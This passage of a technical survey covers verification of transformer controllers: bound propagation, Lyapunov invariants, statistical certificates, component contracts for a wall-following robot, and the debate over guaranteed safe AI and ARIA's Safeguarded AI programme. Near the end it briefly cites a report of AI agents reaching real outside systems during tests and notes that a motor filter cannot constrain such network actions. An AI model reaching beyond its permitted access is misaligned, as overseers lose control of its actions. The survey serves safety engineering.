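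Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, make this choice adjustable. A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so gradient descent can search for the best weights without invalidating the proof. They tested the method on sentiment classifiers with one to three attention layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers, checking whether a sentence keeps its label when the vector for one word moves by up to a given distance. For the three-layer models, the method increased the average certifiable distance, measured in the 2-norm, by 9% on one dataset and 3% on the other. Checking one distance took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed bounds, and finding the largest certifiable distance took about 15 checks.

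Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derive the same weighted averages differently. The larger of two lower bounds is tighter than either, but it is not linear, and carrying it through many layers would take exponential time. They write this maximum using a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then apply existing linear bounds for ReLUs. One version of their method picks one of the two bounds by a quick rule, and the other version optimises the average.

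They ran 1,400 robustness tasks on ten models, with up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Two of the models were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The table gives the average time per task in seconds on one of the two datasets.

| Model | Fixed bounds | Quick rule | Optimised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
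| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

The extra time makes little difference for one layer. With six layers, the optimised version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as the fixed bounds did, and the quick rule certified distances up to 1.8 times as large.

These times are acceptable for a single sentence, but a controller needs a proof for every region of its state space. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided their aircraft's states into 16,384 cells. If a six-layer controller needed 973.5 seconds per cell, the check would take about six months on the same two graphics processors. Liu and colleagues leave transformer-based controllers to future work. Their standard models also use a simplified normalisation step that does not compute the variance, so the results do not carry over directly to an ordinary transformer.

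A solver can avoid false alarms by searching for a violation exactly, provided that it can handle the network's equations. Softmax makes this difficult because it uses exponentials. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 approach by Liao and colleagues for transformers that use sparsemax instead. For two tokens with scores s1 and s2, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (1 + s1 - s2)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1. Verification then becomes a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which come from the products in attention, and standard solvers accept such programs. In the robot example, the solver would treat e as a single variable and find the exact range of the weight, from 0.5 to 1. Exact search can take exponential time, and according to Liu and colleagues the approach scales less well than bound propagation. It also does not apply to a model trained with softmax.

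### The size of the models that tools can handle

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP runs tools on the same problems, on cloud hardware of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the seven competing tools and 25 benchmarks.

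One benchmark consists of two small vision transformers with two and three layers, three attention heads, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They classify small colour images with about 60% accuracy. A tool has 100 seconds to prove that an image keeps its label when every colour value can change by up to 1/255. The designers excluded images that a basic bound-propagation method could verify easily, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation to make the models easier to verify. Only two tools entered it, PyRAT and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

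Llama2-7B, one of the language models that Tran and colleagues steered with BarrierSteer, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 90,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

The number of inputs that vary matters as well as the number of parameters. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, but only five inputs vary. This is encouraging for a controller that receives a few state variables, but less so for one that receives camera images.

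### Why one verified pass does not verify a loop

All these proofs cover a single forward pass. In a control loop, the transformer's output affects its next input, and this can take the plant outside the set the proof covers.

Suppose a transformer imitates the wall robot's base controller, u = 2e, where e is again the distance from the target one metre from the wall. Bound propagation proves that its command is within 0.1 m/s of 2e whenever the robot is within 3 cm of the target. A command error of 0.1 m/s moves the robot by 1 cm per step, so from 3 cm the robot can reach

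0.8 × 3 + 1 = 3.4 cm.

The proof no longer applies there, so the transformer could output anything. If the same error bound holds up to 5 cm from the target, the worst case is 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 cm, and the robot never leaves the verified set. The network and the size of its errors are the same in both cases, but only the second proof covers enough states to support an induction.

An engineer can also enclose the reachable states step by step, as Estornell and colleagues did, but the enclosure may grow even while the robot is settling. If the robot starts within 0.5 m of its target and follows u = 2e exactly, interval arithmetic bounds its speed between -1 and 1 m/s but loses the connection between speed and position. After one step, the enclosure extends 0.6 m from the target, to within 0.4 m of the wall, although the robot can be at most 0.4 m from the target. After ten steps, it extends 1.5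 m either way, past the wall. Keeping the command as a linear function of e avoids this false alarm because the next error is then computed as 0.8e.

Transformers complicate verification further because they usually receive a window of past states, and a proof about the closed loop has to cover every window that the transformer's own commands can produce.

The most useful property to verify is therefore one that induction can extend from a single step to all later steps, such as every state in a set leading to another state in that set, or a Lyapunov function falling at every step. VNN-COMP 2025 includes such a problem, the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor. Kaulen and colleagues list its size as 275 parameters, and it has no attention layers. A second small network replaces the quadrotor's equations, so a proof for the real aircraft would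 also need a bound on the model error.

### An invariant region from a bound on control error

*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni et al., 2026) studies a transformer whose ideal behaviour is known exactly. For a linear plant x(next) = Ax + Bu, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all steps, where the matrix Q weights deviations in the state x and R weights the control effort u. The best controller is u = -Kx, and a standard equation gives K. One transformer learned to imitate this controller for 15 kinds of system, from a pendulum to robot arms, and fine-tuned copies handle 13 more. The transformer receives recent states, Q and R, but not the plant matrices A and B.

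A small training error is not enough to certify the loop, because the training loss compares commands along the optimal controller's trajectories, while the deployed transformer's own commands shape the trajectories it encounters. The loss also grows only logarithmically with large errors. If an error rises from 10 to 100 times the loss's scale, the loss doubles, while the squared error in the cost grows 100-fold.

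To get a guarantee for the loop, write δ for the difference between the transformer's command and the optimal one. The plant then follows

x(next) = (A - BK)x + Bδ.

The optimal loop is stable, so it has a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. One can choose P so that V falls by exactly |x|² at each step when δ is zero. Because |x|² is at least V divided by P's largest eigenvalue λ, each such step reduces √V at least to ρ√V, where ρ² = 1 - 1/λ. The square root of V behaves like a length and obeys the triangle inequality. If δ never exceeds c, then

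√V(next) ≤ ρ√V(now) + βc,

where β is the most that a command error of length one can add to √V. Now suppose √V is at most r. After the next step it is at most ρr + βc, and this is no larger than r if

r ≥ βc / (1 - ρ).

The region where √V ≤ r is then forward invariant. The bound c must hold for every state in the region and every window of past states inside it. For the wall robot, ρ is 0.8 and a command error of c moves the robot by 0.1c, so the smallest such region reaches 0.1c/0.2 = 0.5c from the target. With c = 0.1 m/s, this is the 5 cm found above. The robot then stays at least 0.95 m from the wall, so this would be a safety proof.

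The difficulty is finding c. Bin Mohaya and colleagues bound the error by adding the largest commands that the transformer and the optimal controller could give, after scaling. This ignores that the two commands should nearly agree. The method can't succeed for the wall robot. Within a distance R of the target, the base controller commands up to 2R, so c is at least 2R plus the transformer's largest command. The invariant region must then reach at least 0.5c, which is more than R, so it does not fit inside the region where the bound holds. Plants that are stable without any control can meet the condition more easily.

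The paper does not calculate these constants for any of its 28 systems. An engineer could get a smaller c by applying bound propagation to the difference between the two commands over all windows in the region.

### A statistical certificate for cost

The paper's main result does not need c. It relies on an exact formula for the cost of any sequence of commands up to step τ:

cost = x(0)ᵀSx(0) - x(τ)ᵀSx(τ) + [sum of δᵀWδ].

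The matrix S comes from the same equation as K, and W = R + BᵀSB. The first term is the optimal cost over an infinite horizon, and the second can only reduce the total. The run's cost can therefore exceed the optimum by at most the sum of the weighted squared command errors. If that sum is 10% of the optimal cost, the run's cost is at most 10% above the optimum.

For each system, Bin Mohaya and colleagues simulated 200 runs of 500 steps and took the largest ratio as a threshold. They then simulated 1,000 new runs and counted how many exceeded it. A standard binomial calculation turns this count into an upper limit on the probability that another run will exceed the threshold. If none of the 1,000 runs exceeds the threshold, for example, the limit is 1 - 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Every run used new physical parameters within 10% of their nominal values, one of nine cost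 settings and a new starting state.

All 28 upper limits on the violation probability were below 3.1%, each at 95% confidence. Twenty systems had thresholds below 10%, and nine of these were below 1%. But a low violation probability means little if the threshold is high. For the inverted pendulum, the probability of exceeding the threshold was at most 1.2%, but the threshold was 11, which allows a cost twelve times the optimum. The worst validation run had a ratio of 62.

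The certificate covers cost over 500 steps, not safety. Suppose the wall robot's cost is the sum of its squared distances from the target. Driving to the target at full speed from 2 m away has a cost of 28.7. If the robot then continues 0.6 m past the target and returns, the cost rises by only 1.46, or about 5%. The total is still within 10% of the optimum, but the robot has come within 0.4 m of the wall. The certificate also does not cover what the transformer does after step 500, or plants and starting states that differ from those in the simulations. Switching to the optimal controller at step 500 can cover the later steps, but this requires the plant model that the transformer was meant to do without.

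A separate test, on four systems with two state variables, comes closer to measuring safety. It fitted a region to the starting states of 200 runs and checked whether 1,000 new runs stayed inside it. At most five runs per system failed, and all of them had started outside the region. With 95% confidence, the probability of failure is therefore at most 1.1%. For this to be a safety guarantee over 500 steps, the region would also have to lie within the plant's limits. As with calibration images, certifying a much smaller probability would take far more runs.

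### Updating the weights during operation

A certificate for fixed weights lapses as soon as the weights change. Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, instead derive the rule for changing the weights from the stability proof. Their transformer needs no training in advance. While the plant runs, it estimates the unknown part of the plant's equations and the effect of random disturbances. The controller is

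u = g⁺(ẋ_d - ke - Φ),

where e is the distance from the desired path, ẋ_d is the path's rate of change, Φ is the transformer's estimate and k is a positive gain. The matrix g⁺ converts a desired rate of change into a command. If the estimate were perfect and there were no noise, e would decay exponentially.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function with two parts, the squared tracking error and a weighted squared distance between the current weights θ and the ideal ones. Wrong weights add a term to the rate of change of this function, and its sign is unknown because the ideal weights are unknown. The update rule is

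rate of change of θ = Γ(Jᵀe - σθ),

where J is the derivative of the transformer's output with respect to its weights, and the matrix Γ and the number σ set the speed of learning and forgetting. The Jᵀe part contributes exactly the opposite of the unknown term, so the two cancel. A projection also keeps θ within a fixed range.

Approximation errors and noise remain, so the tracking error need not go to zero. The guarantee is that the tracking and weight errors eventually stay bounded with a certain probability. The lemma behind it requires V, the Lyapunov function, to have an expected rate of change of at most -k1V + k2 while V is below some level m. The probability that V reaches a level ℓ, no higher than m, at any time after t is then at most

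V(0)/m + V(0) exp(-k1t)/ℓ + k2/(k1ℓ).

Only the middle term of the bound decays over time. If V starts at a hundredth of m, the bound never drops below 1%, however long the controller runs. An engineer also cannot monitor V directly, because it includes the distance to the unknown ideal weights.

Akbari and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The effect of each command on the plant is known, and the commands can push every state variable independently. The robot with inertia, whose motor directly changes only its speed, does not meet this condition.
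- The desired path and its rate of change are bounded.
- Some setting of the weights within the permitted range approximates the unknown terms with a bounded error.
- The gains are large enough for the initial error.
- The weights change continuously, whereas a computer updates them in steps.

In a test, a Freefly Astro quadrotor running the controller flew a figure of eight for 240 seconds with a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.2175 m. This average does not bound the largest error, since an error of one metre for 11 seconds and perfect tracking the rest of the time would give almost the same figure.

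## Checking and stating the guarantee for the whole system

In a finished robot, one transformer may both estimate the distance to the wall and propose the speed, with a filter between the proposal and the motor. A theorem may support the guarantee for one part, while test runs support the guarantee for another. To make a single claim about the whole robot, an engineer has to check that these guarantees can be combined.

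### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies the conditions a component relies on and what it guarantees when those conditions hold. For example, the filter's contract might assume that the distance estimate is at most 5 cm too long and guarantee that the robot stays half a metre from the wall. To combine the components, the engineer looks for a guarantee elsewhere in the system to cover each assumption. Any assumption left uncovered becomes an assumption of the guarantee for the whole system.

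Contracts can depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the transformer's distance estimate is reliable only from 0.5 m outward, because closer up the wall fills the whole image. The estimator's contract then assumes that the robot stays at least 0.5 m from the wall, and the filter's contract assumes that the estimate is accurate. If the robot is at 0.3 m and the estimate is 0.4 m too long, both assumptions are false and neither contract is violated, so the two contracts alone do not prove that the robot keeps a safe distance.

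The order of events removes this circularity. The accuracy of the estimate at step k depends on the distance at step k, and the distance at step k + 1 depends on the estimate at step k. If the robot starts at a distance of 0.5 m or more, its first estimate is accurate, so the next distance is safe and the next estimate is also accurate. By induction, the distance is safe and the estimate is accurate at every later step.

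This doesn't work if two guarantees depend on each other within the same step. For instance, motion blur might make the estimate inaccurate at high speed, while the filter needs an accurate estimate to limit the speed. The engineer then needs a bound that depends on neither component, such as the motor's top speed, and must show that the estimate is accurate at every speed up to that bound.

### The complete claim for the wall robot

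Suppose the transformer supplies both the estimated distance d̂ and the proposed speed. From 0.5 m outward, the estimate is at most 5 cm too long, but closer to the wall the error may be larger. The floor may carry the robot up to 1 cm per step closer to the wall than the plant equation predicts. If the filter ignored both errors and only required u ≤ 2(d̂ - 0.5), the worst case would be h(next) = 0.8h - 0.02. The robot could then come closer than 0.5 m, where the 5 cm limit no longer applies, so the contracts would not guarantee any distance. The filter therefore allows for both errors:

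u ≤ 2(d̂ - 0.55) - 0.1.

If this limit is below -1 m/s, the filter commands full reverse. If no estimate arrives in time, the filter commands a reverse speed of 0.1 m/s, which is just enough to cancel the drift caused by the slope. Commanding zero speed would be unsafe because the slope would keep carrying the robot towards the wall.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
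| Operator | Nothing | The robot starts at least 0.5 m from the wall | Judgement that operators follow the procedure |
| Transformer as sensor | A room and lighting like those in the tests, a distance of at least 0.5 m, a speed of at most 1 m/s | d̂ is at most 5 cm too long | Tests in 99 randomly chosen rooms |
| Transformer as proposer | Nothing | Nothing | None needed |
| Filter | d̂ is at most 5 cm too long | A command on time, between -1 and 1 m/s, with u ≤ 2h - 0.1 | Proof of the rule, timing analysis and tests of the software |
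| Motor and floor | A command between -1 and 1 m/s | The distance falls by at most 0.1u + 0.01 m per step | Tests of the motor, judgement about the floors |

The guarantees combine in one line. Since d̂ is at most d + 0.05, the filter's rule implies u ≤ 2h - 0.1, where h is the true margin. Full reverse and the fallback speed satisfy this too whenever h is non-negative. The motor and floor then give

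h(next) ≥ h - 0.1(2h - 0.1) - 0.01 = 0.8h,

so h never becomes negative.

The evidence for the sensor is statistical. The engineer calibrates on 99 whole rooms, covering every distance and speed in the contract, and the largest overestimate is 5 cm. In a new room chosen in the same way, the sensor's overestimates then stay within 5 cm with a probability of at least 99%.

The complete claim is therefore that in a new room of this kind, with a probability of at least 99%, the robot stays at least 0.50 m from the wall at every step, provided that it starts at least that far away, the lighting stays as tested, the floor adds at most 1 cm per step, and the motor and filter software work as specified. Because of the allowances, the robot stops at 0.60 m rather than 0.50 m when the floor is level and the estimates are exact.

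If more than one guarantee is statistical, the engineer has to add up the failure probabilities. For example, if the limit on the floor fails in 0.5% of rooms and the other guarantee fails 1% of the time, the chance that either fails is at most 1.5%, whether or not the failures are related. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) suggests giving two models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores, but that rule is too optimistic for components that must all work. If one component works 80% of the time and the other 60%, their failures may never coincide, so the engineer can count on both working only 40% of the time.

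Zhao's format for recording evidence is more useful here. It stores each safety claim with its test conditions and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact file tested. If someone retrains the wall robot's transformer, the hash no longer matches, which shows that the 99 room tests apply to an older model. Retraining does not require updating the filter's proof.

### Gaps in the claim

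The plant model may be wrong. On a wet floor, the robot might slide 3 cm per step instead of 1 cm. It could then come closer than 0.5 m, where the limit on the sensor's error no longer applies either, so the claim would not guarantee any distance. The filter's checks would all still pass. A separate monitor can compare the robot's motion with the plant equation, but it has to rely on the same estimates. If each can be off by 5 cm either way, the change between two of them can be off by 10 cm, so the monitor may take just over a second to be sure that the floor is causing the difference, and the robot may already be too close by then.

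The specification may omit a harm. The function h depends only on the distance to the wall, and the filter backs the robot away when a distance estimate is short or missing. If someone is standing behind the robot, it can run into them while h is rising. The logs would show no violation, so people usually discover this gap only after an accident or when somebody asks what else the robot could hit.

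The proof may use real numbers while the software uses floating point, which stores only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding in the wall filter's few operations changes the distance by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and the engineer can allow for this in the same way as for the slope. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, neighbouring values between 0.5 m and 1 m are about 4 mm apart, so the allowance has to be larger.

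The special value NaN, which marks an undefined result, is more dangerous because every ordinary comparison with it is false. A filter that lowers the speed only if the proposed speed exceeds the limit will therefore let any proposed speed through when the limit is NaN. The software should treat a NaN estimate as missing and back the robot away.

Rounding is harder to bound in a large network, where even the order of additions can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) - 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ - 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions about a model are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real. He offers no experiment, and the claim is too strong for a short filter whose rounding error has a known bound, but it is a fair warning about bound propagation through a whole transformer. The room tests avoid the problem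 if the robot uses the same hardware and number format, because they measure the errors of the software as it runs.

Finally, the model may control something that the filter does not restrict. Suppose the wall robot's transformer also sets the camera angle. The angle does not appear in h, so the filter lets any change through. If the model tilts the camera towards the ceiling, the estimates may be off by metres, and the room tests would not have revealed this because they used a fixed angle. The engineer can bolt the camera in place or repeat the tests over every angle the model can choose.

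A network connection creates a wider gap, because actions taken through it may not affect the distance to the wall. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents reached real outside systems during tests that year. A filter on motor commands has no effect on such actions. The engineer has to list every output of the computer that runs the model, then filter or disconnect each one.

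### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this approach, which Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, would extend it from a robot and a wall to powerful AI systems in general. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the wall robot, the world model is the plant equation with its error bounds, the specification is h ≥ 0, and the induction serves as the verifier.

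The world model is necessary because harm depends on outcomes. A rule about outputs alone can limit the robot to 0.4 m/s, but whether that speed is safe depends on where the wall is. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overstate the possible effects where feasible. The safety claim for the wall robot would fail this requirement if the world model left out the camera angle.

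Their definition allows weaker guarantees than a proof for all inputs. A reliable upper limit on the probability of harm also qualifies, and so does an estimate of such a limit that converges to the right value with more computation. They want collective deliberation to set the acceptable level of risk.

One argument against relying on tests alone is that their results may not hold when conditions change. A self-driving car may complete a million safe miles, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The history of bridges also supports the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better, although bridge builders still rely on safety margins and inspections.

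Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. They expect advanced AI to make the necessary verification feasible soon.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme set up by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for applications.

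The programme has since changed course. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by its new director, Nora Ammann, explains that the original aim was partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. AI also progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that help general AI agents write and check proofs.

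ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, though the first-round projects continue. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann expects the programme to end in late 2027. She still hopes to reach physical systems later, including ones that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

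Published results from the physical side are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's page does not report a measured safety guarantee for a supply chain in operation. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verification can work on real systems. Its verified software components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is strong evidence about software security, but it does not show that anyone can prove how a helicopter will fly in bad weather.

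### Whether useful world models exist

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious AI threats involve people, bodies and societies, for which nobody has a usable model. One of his engineering examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on it, but the proof covered only errors in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. He also notes that self-driving cars have no proof that they will not crash, despite heavy investment.

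These examples show that today's proofs cover much less than Tegmark and Omohundro hope for, but not that broader proofs are impossible. Dickson's argument from biology sets too high a standard. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We therefore cannot predict exactly how a new virus will affect a person. But a guarantee may need only a bound, just as the wall filter needs a limit on the floor's effect and not a map of every bump.

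In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader makes a similar objection and points to a narrower proposal for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would not need a model of the human body, but it would also not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from its list. Dickson quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as seeking a broader guarantee, a limit on the risk that any given sequence will be used to cause harm, and his objection is stronger against that goal.

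Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The claim about the wall robot does depend on a judgement about floors, but the engineer could tell from the written model which floors to inspect. He also argues that models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. The competition results for small vision transformers support him, but the objection does not apply to a filter, because its proof does not depend on the transformer's weights.

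Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that the approach is useful even if it only works in bounded domains, and that it was never meant to make chatbots safe. Their examples are power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, and critical software, where proofs could remove weaknesses that a hostile AI might exploit. HACMS supports the claim about software. For physical systems, the filters and certified controllers in earlier sections show that proofs can cover narrow tasks under stated assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that such proofs scale to a national grid. ARIA's change of course does not settle the matter, because the agency attributes it to faster AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems.

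The reply also narrows the original goal. If the danger comes from a general AI system that can act in many ways, a proof about a power grid protects the grid but not everything else the system can reach. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop that carries out its answers.

Both sides expect AI to help with writing proofs. Theodore Ehrenborg presented measurements of this in a March 2026 seminar, *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*. Given only a specification, a language model wrote code and proved it correct in 27% of tasks in the proof language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. On harder problems from a real cryptography library, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Stronger models may do much better. Both benchmarks supply the specification, so they don't test whether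 AI can write the world models and specifications, which Dickson considers the harder part.
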